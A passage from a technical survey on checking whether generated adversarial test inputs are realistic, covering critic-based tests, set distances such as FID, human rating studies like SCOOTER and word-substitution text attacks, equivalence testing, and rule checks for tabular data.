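KL(q‖P) ≥ E_q[T(x)] − E_P[exp(T(x) − 1)],

where E_q and E_P are averages over steered and real inputs. The two sides are equal when T(x) = log(q(x)/P(x)) + 1.

This best critic depends on q. A critic trained on a generator's ordinary samples learns to detect their flaws, but steering can produce different ones. *Decay-Region Group Delay as a Forensic Cue for AI-Generated Impulsive Sounds* (2026) shows how badly a detector can transfer to a new generator. The researchers trained detectors on sounds from all but one of several generators, then tested them on the one left out. They measured the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real sound. One network scored 0.918 when the missing generator was Stable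 Audio and 0.457, slightly worse than guessing, when it was AudioLDM2. Steered and unsteered samples from one generator may differ less than sounds from these two generators do, but only a critic trained on steered samples can avoid the problem.

The critic also needs separate data for training and testing. A large enough network can memorise which training inputs are real, and would then classify them with 100% accuracy even if the real and generated inputs came from the same source. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) describes critics that overfitted in this way when trained on only 1,000 digits. Their distance estimates on the training images and on new images diverged, and became unreliable.

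*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) uses a classifier's held-out accuracy as the statistic in a significance test. If both sets come from the same distribution, the accuracy on n held-out inputs is approximately normal with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n), according to the summary in *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022). With 400 held-out inputs, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 54.1% is significant at the 5% level.

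A test of this size can easily miss rare artefacts. Suppose that 5% of the steered samples are obvious artefacts and the rest match real data exactly. Even a perfect classifier is right only 52.5% of the time, because it cannot tell the other samples from real inputs. Detecting this difference four times out of five takes about 2,500 held-out inputs. Accuracy also ignores the classifier's confidence. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) instead ranks the inputs by the classifier's output, which uses more of the information.

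A critic can also succeed when the generated inputs are realistic. Suppose the target fails on 1% of a perfect generator's samples, and a search keeps only those. Every kept sample was drawn from P, but a critic that has learned where the target fails can separate them from ordinary real inputs with 99.5% accuracy, because the search selected for failures. A fairer comparison uses real inputs that the target also gets wrong, although there may be too few of them to train a critic.

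A critic can also score a single input. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) explains that, with equal numbers of real and generated inputs, the best classifier outputs C(x) = P(x)/(P(x) + q(x)). An output of 0.01 therefore means that x is 99 times as probable under q as under P. A trained network only approximates the best classifier, and its output is least trustworthy for inputs unlike anything in either training set.

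Some critics can't be used to score how realistic a single input is, even in theory. A Wasserstein critic, which many GANs use as their discriminator, learns to give real inputs a higher average score than generated ones, with a limit on how quickly the score can change as the input changes. *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) gives an example in which a perfect Wasserstein critic separates the two sets correctly on average but assigns its highest scores to points away from the real data.

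### Distances between sets

The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which appeared in the comparisons of steering methods, compares sets without training a new critic. A network trained on ImageNet turns every image into a list of features. Let μ_r and μ_g be the average features of the real and generated images, and let Σ_r and Σ_g be their covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together. The distance is

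‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If there is only one feature, this reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation.

*Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (2024) explains that the formula treats the features as Gaussian. It therefore depends only on their means and covariances. Suppose that a feature of real images is −1 or +1 with equal probability. If a generator produces 0 half the time, −√2 a quarter of the time and +√2 a quarter of the time, its feature has the same mean (0) and standard deviation (1). The distance is then zero, although none of the generated values occur in real data.

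The distance also averages over the whole set. For example, a single feature might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real images. If 99% of the images in a generated set match the real ones and 1% are shifted by five standard deviations, the distance is about 0.016. It is also about 0.016 if every image is shifted by about 0.13 standard deviations. The distance is therefore almost no help in deciding whether a particular failure is an artefact.

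Precision and recall, which Tanielian and colleagues used, measure two kinds of fault separately. In the common version, each real image is the centre of a ball in feature space whose radius is the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball built the same way around the generated images.

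Precision classes each generated image as inside or outside the balls, but this can easily be wrong. An unusual real photograph, far from all the others, gets a very large ball, and any artefact inside it counts as realistic. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, found that precision and recall aren't robust against such outliers and can fail to show that two sets come from the same distribution. They proposed density, which counts how many balls contain each generated image, and coverage, the share of real images whose balls contain at least one generated image.

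*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six pairs of these replacement measures on simple artificial data for which the expected results were roughly known. Every measure failed many of the tests. Density should be close to 1 for a perfect generator, but it reached about 200 for some poor ones in high dimensions. Dataset size affected every measure, in many cases even at around 10,000 data points. *Position* concludes that none of the measures can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms.

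In one of their tests that is particularly relevant to artefacts, the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and were identical in many others, and all the measures failed. Most of them rely on ordinary distances, where the many matching dimensions outweigh the one that differs. The 25-year-old with 30 years of employment could pass for the same reason, since the rest of the loan application looks normal. Räisä and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect measure can still be useful, and their artificial tests don't show how often these faults occur with real images. A tester can at least calculate the same measure for a second set of real inputs for comparison.

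### The universal critic

Theis proposes a score for a single input that doesn't require samples from q:

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x).

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A high U(x) means that x has a much shorter description than expected from its probability under P, which is evidence that something simpler than P produced it.

For 100 fair tosses that all come up heads, −log₂ P(x) is 100. If the shortest program that prints 100 heads takes 20 bits, U is 100 − 20 = 80. The shortest program for an ordinary sequence has to list the tosses, which takes about 100 bits, so U is around zero or slightly negative.

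Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, give a condition that makes such scores easy to interpret. The sum of P(x) · 2^U(x) over all possible inputs must not exceed 1, which means that 2^U averages at most 1 over genuine inputs. If more than one genuine input in 2⁸⁰ scored 80 or higher, those inputs alone would push the average above 1. So the chance that a fair coin produces a score of 80 or more is at most 2^(−80), or about one in 10²⁴. (K satisfies this condition if no valid program is the beginning of another.)

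The figure of 20 bits is an assumption, because K depends on the programming language. In Python, `print("1"*100)` has 14 characters, or 112 bits at eight bits each, so a score based on that program would be −12. An ordinary sequence would score even lower, but the bound would no longer give a reason for suspicion. With 1,000 heads, the program needs only one more character, and the score is 880. The choice of language therefore makes a large difference only for short inputs.

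The score also covers the faults that earlier scores missed. A long sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails has a short program, and so does a flat grey image, even though an image model may assign it a high probability. Hamdi and colleagues build a critic from a subtler fault, which is that people who make up a sequence of coin tosses make the runs too short. The longest run of heads in n fair tosses is usually close to log₂ n, or about 10 for 1,000 tosses. The universal critic can't score a sequence much lower than this or any other such computable critic does.

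"Much lower" can allow a large gap when there is only one input, because U subtracts roughly the number of bits needed to describe the alternative source. Suppose a generator's artefacts require 1,000 extra bits per image under P, but describing how the generator produces them takes 10,000 bits. For a single image, the guarantee is useless. For a batch of 100 images, the description takes only 100 bits per image, so the average score per image is at least 900. Scoring a batch also exposes a generator that always returns the same realistic photograph, which no single-image score can do.

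No program can compute K for every input. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would be less than a million bits, which is a contradiction. One can still find an upper limit, because K is at most the length of any program that outputs x, or the combined length of a compressed copy of x and the program that unpacks it.

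This suggests replacing K(x) with the size of a compressed file. Theis reports that Joan Serrà and colleagues did so with methods such as PNG, and the preference for foreign images virtually disappeared. House numbers had looked likely partly because they are simple, and subtracting the file size corrects for that. But an ordinary compressor misses most kinds of regularity. A short program can generate the first million binary digits of π, but PNG could not compress them, so they would score as random.

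Other approximations compare P with a second probability model. A trained critic does this for one known alternative, q, using log(q(x)/P(x)). Theis finds a similar ratio in classifier-free guidance, the exaggeration step that ScoreAdv uses. Strong guidance moves an image towards what is probable for a given text prompt and away from what is probable for images in general, whose distribution acts as a broad mixture of alternatives. When researchers used image diffusion models this way to create 3D objects from text, the scenes were blurry without guidance and best with very strong guidance, as one would expect if the ratio matters more than the likelihood. Theis offered this interpretation after the fact, though.

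### Circular scores

A good score is weak evidence of realism if the search optimised it. Theis notes that a score's weaknesses often appear only when somebody optimises it, because a score that works on a fixed set of flaws must then handle any flaw the optimiser can reach. For example, the latent codes that Pasquini and colleagues found passed a test much like the penalty the search had minimised, but still produced foreign images. Keeping only the best-scoring results from many attempts has the same effect, even if the search never uses the score's gradient.

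One remedy is to keep a separate critic for evaluation. *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017) trains such a critic on validation images and generated ones, and the generator never receives its gradients. But a separate critic may still miss the same flaws as the training critic. In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020), a GAN scored better than two other types of generator when a newly trained critic computed the score. The paper suggests this may simply be because the GAN's training objective resembles the score. FID raises a similar concern when the target is an ImageNet classifier, because FID's features come from another ImageNet classifier, and an image that fools one classifier often fools others.

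The other form of circularity arises when the generator under test supplies the score. A tester may use the generator's own distribution p in place of P, because p is available and P isn't. But a generator produces artefacts because p gives them too much probability. If it draws the wrong number plate on 20% of cars, those plates are normal under p. When a search only samples and filters, its divergence from p depends only on the failure rate, not on the share of failures that are artefacts. Karczewski and colleagues used a diffusion model's own likelihood to guide the sampling and then to rate the results, which is circular in both ways. The cartoons this produced scored better than the model's ordinary samples.

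The same thing happens with text when a language model writes a test message and its own perplexity is used to measure the message's realism. A second model helps only if it makes different errors, which is doubtful if both models learned from the same data in the same way. A critic trained on fresh real inputs doesn't rely on either model's probabilities.

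## Human judgement, and how well automatic scores agree with it

A tester who doubts a computed score can show the inputs to people instead. Human raters don't share the generator's errors, and the search usually hasn't been optimised against their judgements. But it is easy to design a human study that makes an attack look better than it is.

### The question and the comparison group

Small changes in how a question is worded can change how people judge adversarial text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) discusses attacks that swap words for synonyms until a text classifier fails. Studies of these attacks often asked people how "similar" the altered text was to the original. That question favours the attack, because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. Morris and colleagues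 instead asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning.

The question put to raters also has to match the claim. To find out whether an input could occur in actual use, for example, the tester has to describe that use, perhaps by showing raters a sample of real uploads and asking whether the new image could be one of them.

People also suspect that unaltered inputs have been altered. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed people short reviews of films and services, some of which a program had altered. Participants suspected a computer of altering 21.4% of the unaltered reviews. A suspicion rate for adversarial inputs therefore means little without the rate for unaltered inputs from the same session.

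Unsteered samples should be a second comparison group, as in the StyleGAN study by Poursaeed and colleagues. If people reject steered and unsteered samples equally often, steering less won't make the samples more realistic, but a better generator might. For an attack that edits photographs with a diffusion model, the equivalent control is to pass each photograph through the model without steering the output towards an error.

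Other controls concern the raters themselves. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), workers also rated the similarity of two identical texts, which shows how far ratings fall short of perfect even when the texts don't differ. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared machine-altered reviews with untouched ones and with adversarial versions written by people. It used separate raters for sentiment and naturalness so that answering one question couldn't influence a rater's answer to the other.

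### Careless raters and careful ones

Careless raters make generated inputs look more realistic. If a fifth of the raters answer at random, the average difference between real and generated inputs shrinks by a fifth. Attention checks therefore matter most when researchers hope to find no difference.

The most thorough design for images is SCOOTER, by Fazlija and colleagues, who recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants first had to pass a colour vision test with five images. They then read an explanation of common kinds of editing and had to pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs.

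In the main study, participants saw 106 images one at a time: 50 real photographs, 50 adversarial images and 6 attention checks. Three of the checks were badly corrupted photographs, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two or more checks was excluded. Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 people to the first experiment. 17 failed the colour vision test, 16 failed the comprehension check, 5 failed the attention checks and 16 dropped out for other reasons, which left 74. Some of those who failed the colour vision test were probably inattentive rather than colour-blind, because they never chose the option "I don't see a digit".

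Because of this screening, everyone who remained had shown some skill at spotting edits. The study was also advertised as "How good are you at detecting modified images?" and had a leaderboard. These participants were probably more suspicious than someone scrolling through photographs on a phone. In one experiment, Fazlija and colleagues also included seven people who got only four of the six pairs right. This changed the averages by less than 0.03 points on a five-point scale, but seven people out of 68 couldn't have changed them much.

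### Showing that two groups are alike

If a small study finds no statistically significant difference between real and generated images, the images may be equally convincing, or the study may have been too small to detect the difference. Lakens (2017) writes in *Equivalence Tests* that people often confuse these two cases. He found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the conclusion on a non-significant result.

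No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but a study can show that it is too small to matter. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. (According to *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, more powerful tests exist, but TOST is the most common choice for comparing two separate groups.) Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a tolerance Δ, the smallest difference that would matter. Let D be the average rating of real images minus the average rating of generated ones, and let SE be the standard error of D. The researcher then calculates

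t_L = (D + Δ)/SE and t_U = (D − Δ)/SE.

A large positive t_L is evidence that the true difference is above −Δ, and a large negative t_U is evidence that it is below Δ. In a large study with the usual 5% error level, the groups count as equivalent if t_L is at least 1.645 and t_U is at most −1.645. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −Δ and Δ.

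An ordinary test checks whether the difference could be zero, so any combination of results from the two tests is possible. The table gives hypothetical results for a tolerance of 0.2.

| D | SE | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.18 to 0.48 | No | No |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.10 | No | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
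| 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.94 to 1.26 | Yes | No |

The study in the first row is too small to support either conclusion, although a paper might report it as "no significant difference". In the third row, people can tell the groups apart on average, but the difference is too small to matter to the researcher.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. By the formula in Lakens, if the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 17.1 × (σ/Δ)² independent ratings per group, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and Δ is the tolerance. In SCOOTER, σ was about 1.3 for real photographs and Δ was 0.2, which gives about 720 ratings per group. Halving the tolerance would quadruple that number. Ratings by the same person aren't independent, so a real study needs more. SCOOTER collected at least 2,500 ratings per group for every attack and analysed them with a statistical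 model that allows for each participant having seen a different random selection of images.

The tolerance is the hardest part to justify. In *How Real Is Real?* (2024), an earlier prototype, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues explained that they couldn't calculate a sample size in advance because nobody had established what effect size to expect. They planned to invite 690 people per attack, but the first three experiments had between 61 and 74 participants each. From each of these groups, they drew 50 million random subsets of 50 people and recalculated the averages. The average for real photographs varied most in the first experiment, from 0.75 to 1.11 around 0.92, so they set the tolerance at 0.2 and used 50 people per attack from then on.

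This tolerance reflects how much the average changes with the choice of raters, which has little to do with how large a difference would matter in practice. The simulation probably understates that variation, because subsets of 50 people drawn from a group of 61 share most of their members.

A set of images could also pass while containing obvious artefacts. Suppose that real photographs average 0.9, that everyone rates 5% of the generated images −2, and that the rest of the generated images also average 0.9. The difference in averages is 0.05 × 2.9 = 0.145, which is within the tolerance. Measuring what share of a search's failures are artefacts therefore still requires looking at the ratings of individual images.

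### Seven attacks on one classifier

The target was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on perturbed images to make it harder to fool. Fazlija and colleagues chose 2,966 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly, and checked by hand that none had watermarks, coloured borders or other visible editing. Participants rated each image from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). All the adversarial images they saw had fooled the target.

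Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, cAdv recolours some regions with a colourisation model, and NCF (Natural Color Fool) gives each region colours taken from a collection of realistic scenes. The other three are the diffusion attacks DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP, described earlier. The six experiments on these attacks had 346 participants, who gave 17,300 ratings to real photographs and 17,300 to adversarial images. A seventh experiment, with 50 more people, tested GA-DMI-FSA, which looks for the smallest change that fools a group of other classifiers, without using the target itself.

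| Attack | Fooled the target | Average for adversarial images | Average for real photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

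No attack passed the equivalence test, and even the smallest difference was about five times the tolerance of 0.2. Failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove that people can see a difference, as the first row of the earlier table shows. But the p-value for the claim that the difference is below 0.2 was almost exactly 1 for every attack, so a test of the claim that it is above 0.2 would have been highly significant.

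Average results from Fazlija and colleagues suggest a fairly strong trade-off between an attack's success rate and how unaltered its images look. Across the seven attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and how altered the images looked is about 0.9, although Fazlija and colleagues conclude that the two don't correlate. A trade-off would fit the evidence from steering, where stronger steering generally finds more errors and lowers image quality. But seven attacks are few, and they differ in much more than strength.

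The trade-off also makes the best results hard to interpret. AdvPP fooled the target on only 241 photographs, and these may have been the ones that needed the least change. NCF's average covers nearly the whole collection, including photographs where AdvPP failed. A fairer comparison would use only the photographs where both attacks succeeded.

The ratings of real photographs fell from about 1.0 to 0.5 when the adversarial images were more convincing. Participants also took longer, about 8.3 seconds per image for AdvPP and ACA compared with about 6 for the colour attacks. People apparently judge a photograph partly by what they have just seen. The real photographs therefore have to be rated in the same session as the adversarial images, because a score from another experiment could be off by more than the tolerance.

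The attacks left different traces. NCF often spread strong colours across the picture, and cAdv added distinct coloured patches. DiffAttack smoothed textures and damaged any writing in the picture. AdvPP sharpened edges slightly and distorted backgrounds. ACA made practically a new picture, with an abstract version of the main object and much less detail in the background.

### How far these results carry

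The participants judged whether an image had been modified, which is a stricter test than whether it is plausible. They were told to count social media filters and turning an image grey as modifications. People upload many filtered photographs, so a deployed classifier will receive some. An image can therefore fail this test and still be a realistic input for a phone app. The SemAdv images, which have a greyish tint, are a likely example.

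The test was also lenient because it didn't ask people what each image showed. The success rates assume that every adversarial image keeps its label, which is doubtful for pictures as abstract as ACA's. Checking this would take only one more question per image.

The target was also unusually robust. Attacks on it have to make larger changes than attacks on an ordinary classifier, and Fazlija and colleagues say that the colour changes looked less pronounced in the sample images of the original papers. They checked whether images that also fooled other classifiers looked worse to people, and found almost no relationship (rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08). But the six attacks in this check all had access to the robust target and were aimed at it, so we can't tell from this check how visible the changes would be if the target were easier to fool.

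The validity of generated failures may also depend on the system under test. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites an earlier human assessment by Riccio and Tonella, who found that generated failures were more likely to be invalid when that system was of high quality. This is expected, since a better system has fewer genuine failures to find, so invalid inputs make up a larger share of the failures found.

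Participants in the SCOOTER study never saw images that the same diffusion models had made without any push towards an error, so the study can't show how much the search for errors contributed to people noticing the finished images. ACA's pictures, for example, might have looked almost as abstract without it. The attacks also edited existing photographs, so the results have little bearing on images made from scratch, which don't have to preserve a particular photograph.

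### Automatic judges of the same images

The SCOOTER ratings can also be used to test automatic scores against human judgement. Fazlija and colleagues calculated eight measures for each of the six main attacks, including the Fréchet distance, precision, recall, density and coverage. On each measure, they gave the best attack five points and the worst none. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, rate every image, one at a time, on the same scale from −2 to +2 and with much the same instructions as the participants. They counted a rating as correct if it was positive for a real photograph or negative for an adversarial image.

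| | People's average | GPT-4o's average | GPT-4o correct | Points from eight measures (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.87 | 1.81 | 95.8% | – |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% | 17 |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% | 21 |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% | 11 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% | 21 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% | 19 |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% | 31 |

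NCF ranked first by a wide margin on the combined measures, although people found its images the most obviously altered. NCF's Fréchet distance was 147, compared with 1,865 for AdvPP.

Part of this disagreement probably comes from set size. The measures used every successful image, about 2,700 for NCF but only 241 for AdvPP. The Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small sets, because a few hundred images can't reproduce the statistics of thousands of photographs even if every image is perfect. The two attacks with the fewest images had the two largest distances. The kernel distance, which compares sets in a similar way but is usually calculated to avoid this bias, ranked SemAdv first, AdvPP second and NCF third. That is closer to the human order, though it still placed NCF above ACA. A tester can avoid the problem by comparing sets of equal size made from the same photographs.

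Scores for individual images don't depend on the size of the set. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 such scores that compare an altered image with its original. They calculated the rank correlation between each score and the average human rating, where 1 means both put the images in the same order and 0 means no relationship. The score that agreed best overall, TOPIQ, uses a neural network to estimate image quality. Its correlation was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks.

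Even a perfect automatic score couldn't have reached a correlation of 1 with the human averages, because those averages contain a lot of chance variation. NCF's images had fewer than two ratings each, on average, and those of DiffAttack and ACA had just over two, so low correlations for these attacks are weak evidence against the scores. TOPIQ's correlation of only 0.10 on AdvPP's images is a more serious failure, because those images had about ten ratings each. They were also the images that people found hardest to judge.

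GPT-4o has a similar weakness. It was right about at least 88% of the images from four attacks, but it called most AdvPP images real. A search that used GPT-4o as a filter would have kept most of these images, although people on average rated them as modified.

The accuracy figures are harsher than necessary, though, because they treat zero as the dividing line for every rater. GPT-4o was much more confident than people about real photographs, giving them an average of 1.81. Its average for AdvPP was 1.31 points lower, a slightly larger difference than the 1.11 points for people. A tester who compared GPT-4o's two averages would have correctly concluded that the AdvPP images didn't match real photographs, so GPT-4o did better at comparing groups than at judging single images.

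The main reason to use a model judge is that it costs less than human raters. Rating 2,966 images with GPT-4o cost about $5 at June 2025 prices, while a human study of one attack cost roughly £215. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o, so its 29.5% is a poor guide to how well they would do. Fazlija and colleagues have published the images and the human ratings, so anyone can run the same check on a newer judge.

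### Human studies of adversarial text

The main human studies of adversarial text predate today's language models, which can write a whole message from scratch. They cover attacks that replace words one at a time. Their results still show how much an attack's measured success can fall when people check its output.

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with supposed synonyms. One attack changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", and a film classifier then labelled the comment negative. The team chose 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and collected ten human ratings per example. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means agreeing that the changes preserved the meaning, TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

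In another test, workers guessed whether short film reviews were original or altered by a computer. They answered "altered" 570 times out of 1,000 for reviews altered by TextFooler, and 186 times out of 1,000 for original reviews. Overall, 69.2% of their answers were correct, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Morris and colleagues then tightened the attack until people agreed, on average, that it preserved meaning. They required much higher automatic similarity scores for both replacement words and whole sentences, and rejected any change that added an error detected by a grammar checker. Workers then guessed correctly only 58.8% of the time. But most of the attack's original successes had depended on changes that people would not have accepted. Under the stricter rules, its success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on film reviews, and from at least 85% to less than 15% on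 four other datasets.

The same experiments showed that loose standards can distort comparisons between attacks. When Morris and colleagues gave TextFooler's and GeneticAttack's searches the same limits, GeneticAttack's did slightly better. TextFooler's published success rate had been higher because it accepted worse text.

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 378 participants, nine attacks and more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words. They found only six earlier papers that had tested both whether people still gave the text its intended label and whether it seemed natural, and five of those had fewer than ten participants.

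In the new study, each participant read five altered and five original reviews without knowing which were which.

| | Altered reviews | Original reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People gave the intended label | 71.9% | 88.8% |
| People thought a computer had altered the text | 60.3% | 21.4% |
| Average clarity (1 to 4) | 2.60 | 3.44 |

With equal numbers of both kinds, the second row corresponds to about 69.5% correct guesses, almost the same as the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues found with different raters and a single attack.

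Results varied a lot between attacks. For BAE and CLARE, people gave the intended label only 55.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between "positive" and "negative". Replacing more words made people more suspicious of a text but had no measurable effect on how often they gave the intended label. Unclear writing seems to have been the main reason people suspected a text. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they found least clear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear.

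For four attacks, Dyrmishi and colleagues found no significant difference from the originals in how often people gave the intended label. This doesn't show that the rates are equivalent, because the design implies only about 210 ratings per attack. For FGA, one of the four, people gave the intended label 84.2% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the originals. A rough 90% confidence interval for that drop runs from about 0.3 to 9 percentage points.

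Both teams also used LanguageTool, a grammar checker with thousands of rules. Morris and colleagues recommend automatic checks because grammar follows rules, but Dyrmishi and colleagues argue against replacing people with such a tool. In their study, LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts, whereas participants who saw the original and altered versions together said the changes had added errors in 40.6% of cases.

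Dyrmishi and colleagues also report two stranger results. People seemed to suspect texts with grammar errors less often than texts without them, and they seemed to find fewer errors as more words changed, while LanguageTool found more. The questionnaire asked whether the text "respects grammar rules", so a "yes" meant that the grammar was fine. The analysis may have reversed both results by counting "yes" as reporting an error. The 40.6% isn't affected, because it comes from a separate question that asked directly about added errors. LanguageTool still missed many of the faults that people noticed, perhaps because a badly chosen synonym can make a sentence sound wrong without breaking any rule.

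## Checks against known rules and against real cases

Testers can use scores or human raters to judge whether an input looks realistic overall, but sometimes they can make a more specific check. If the total on a generated invoice differs from the sum of its items, the invoice is wrong however genuine it looks. And if a search suggests that a classifier fails on flies sitting on flowers, a tester can collect real photographs of flies on flowers and see whether the classifier fails on those too.

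### Rules for tables of data

People who work with loan applications or patient records can often write down relations that every row must satisfy. Many of these are linear inequalities of the form

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b ≥ 0,

where the x's are the values in a row and the w's and b are fixed numbers. For example, a patient's highest haemoglobin reading minus the lowest can't be negative. A total that must equal the sum of its parts takes two inequalities, one for "at least the sum" and one for "at most the sum".

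In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) trained five generators on each of six real datasets, with 4 to 31 rules apiece, and counted the generated rows that broke at least one rule.

| Dataset | Best of five generators | Worst of five generators |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses (URL) | 3.0% | 11.1% |
| Loans (LCLD) | 3.9% | 100% |
| Home credit (Heloc) | 41.6% | 57.0% |
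| News articles (News) | 44.8% | 72.6% |
| Steel plates (FSP) | 63.7% | 74.3% |
| Hospital patients (WiDS) | 78.2% | 99.9% |

In 16 of the 30 combinations, more than half the rows broke a rule. At such rates, most of the failures a search reports could easily be artefacts.

These figures partly reflect the number of rules. If a generator breaks each of 31 rules 10% of the time, independently, 96% of its rows break at least one. The count also ignores the size of the fault, so a total that is off by a penny counts the same as one that is off by a million. The study did not include diffusion models for tables, which may do better.

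Stoian and colleagues repair the rows with a constraint layer, a final step that changes values only as far as the rules require. The user chooses an order for the columns. For each column in turn, the layer calculates the lowest and highest values that the rules allow, given the final values in the earlier columns. If the generated value lies outside this range, the layer moves it to the nearest limit.

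Suppose the highest reading must be at least the lowest, and the lowest must be above 5. If the generator produces a highest reading of 7 and a lowest of 3, the layer keeps the 7 and raises the 3 to just above 5. If both readings are 3, the layer has to raise both, because the two rules together imply that the highest reading must also be above 5. The layer works out such combined rules in advance. Otherwise it would leave the highest reading at 3, and no value for the lowest would satisfy both rules.

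Testers can apply the layer to finished rows or build it into the generator during training. Gradients can pass through the layer, so a search over latent codes could in principle include it and consider only rows that satisfy the rules. A tester who repairs a row after the search has to run the target on it again, because the repaired row may no longer cause an error.

### What the rules leave out

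None of the rows broke a rule after repair. Stoian and colleagues then trained six kinds of classifier to tell generated rows from real ones. The table gives the classifiers' average AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| Generator | No repair | Repair after training | Layer built into training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.934 |
| GOGGLE | 0.943 | 0.942 | 0.937 |
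| TableGAN | 0.926 | 0.922 | 0.917 |
| CTGAN | 0.920 | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| TVAE | 0.892 | 0.902 | 0.898 |

Repairing the rows made almost no difference to the classifiers. A row that breaks a valid rule is unrealistic, but a row that satisfies every rule may still be easy to recognise as generated. Rules usually exclude impossible combinations but don't limit how often unlikely ones occur. For instance, a generator could make half of all loan applicants 97 years old without breaking any rule about age.

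Repair may also leave its own traces. In the haemoglobin example, both readings ended up at exactly 5.1, and a hospital dataset with thousands of such patients would look odd. This might explain why repair after training made the rows from CTGAN and TVAE slightly easier to detect.

Rules are weaker still when the target receives only a summary of an object. For example, a malware detector may convert each program into a list of numbers. An attacker can change the numbers while respecting every written rule, but there may be no working program that produces the new list. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such attacks from those that modify the program itself. If every modification keeps the program working, the result is necessarily a real program, although an analyst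 may still find it strange.

A rule can also be too strict. Real records contain typing errors, and a deployed model has to handle them. Running the rules on real data first can show which ones are too strict. If 2% of real rows break a rule, a generated row that breaks it isn't necessarily unrealistic.

### Collisions in a learned traffic model

Traffic has rules too, such as that cars can't move sideways and seldom leave the road. But a simulated car can obey the laws of physics and still drive as no person would. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines a physical model with one trained on recorded traffic. Its method, STRIVE, searches for traffic scenarios in which a car collides while following the path chosen by its planner, the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car goes.

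STRIVE starts with eight seconds of real traffic from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. It keeps the first two seconds and changes the other six. Each vehicle has its own latent code, and a neural network called the prior estimates which codes are likely, given the road layout and the vehicle's recent movement. A decoder turns the codes into accelerations, and a simple physical model turns those into paths, so even an unlikely code produces motion that a vehicle could physically perform.

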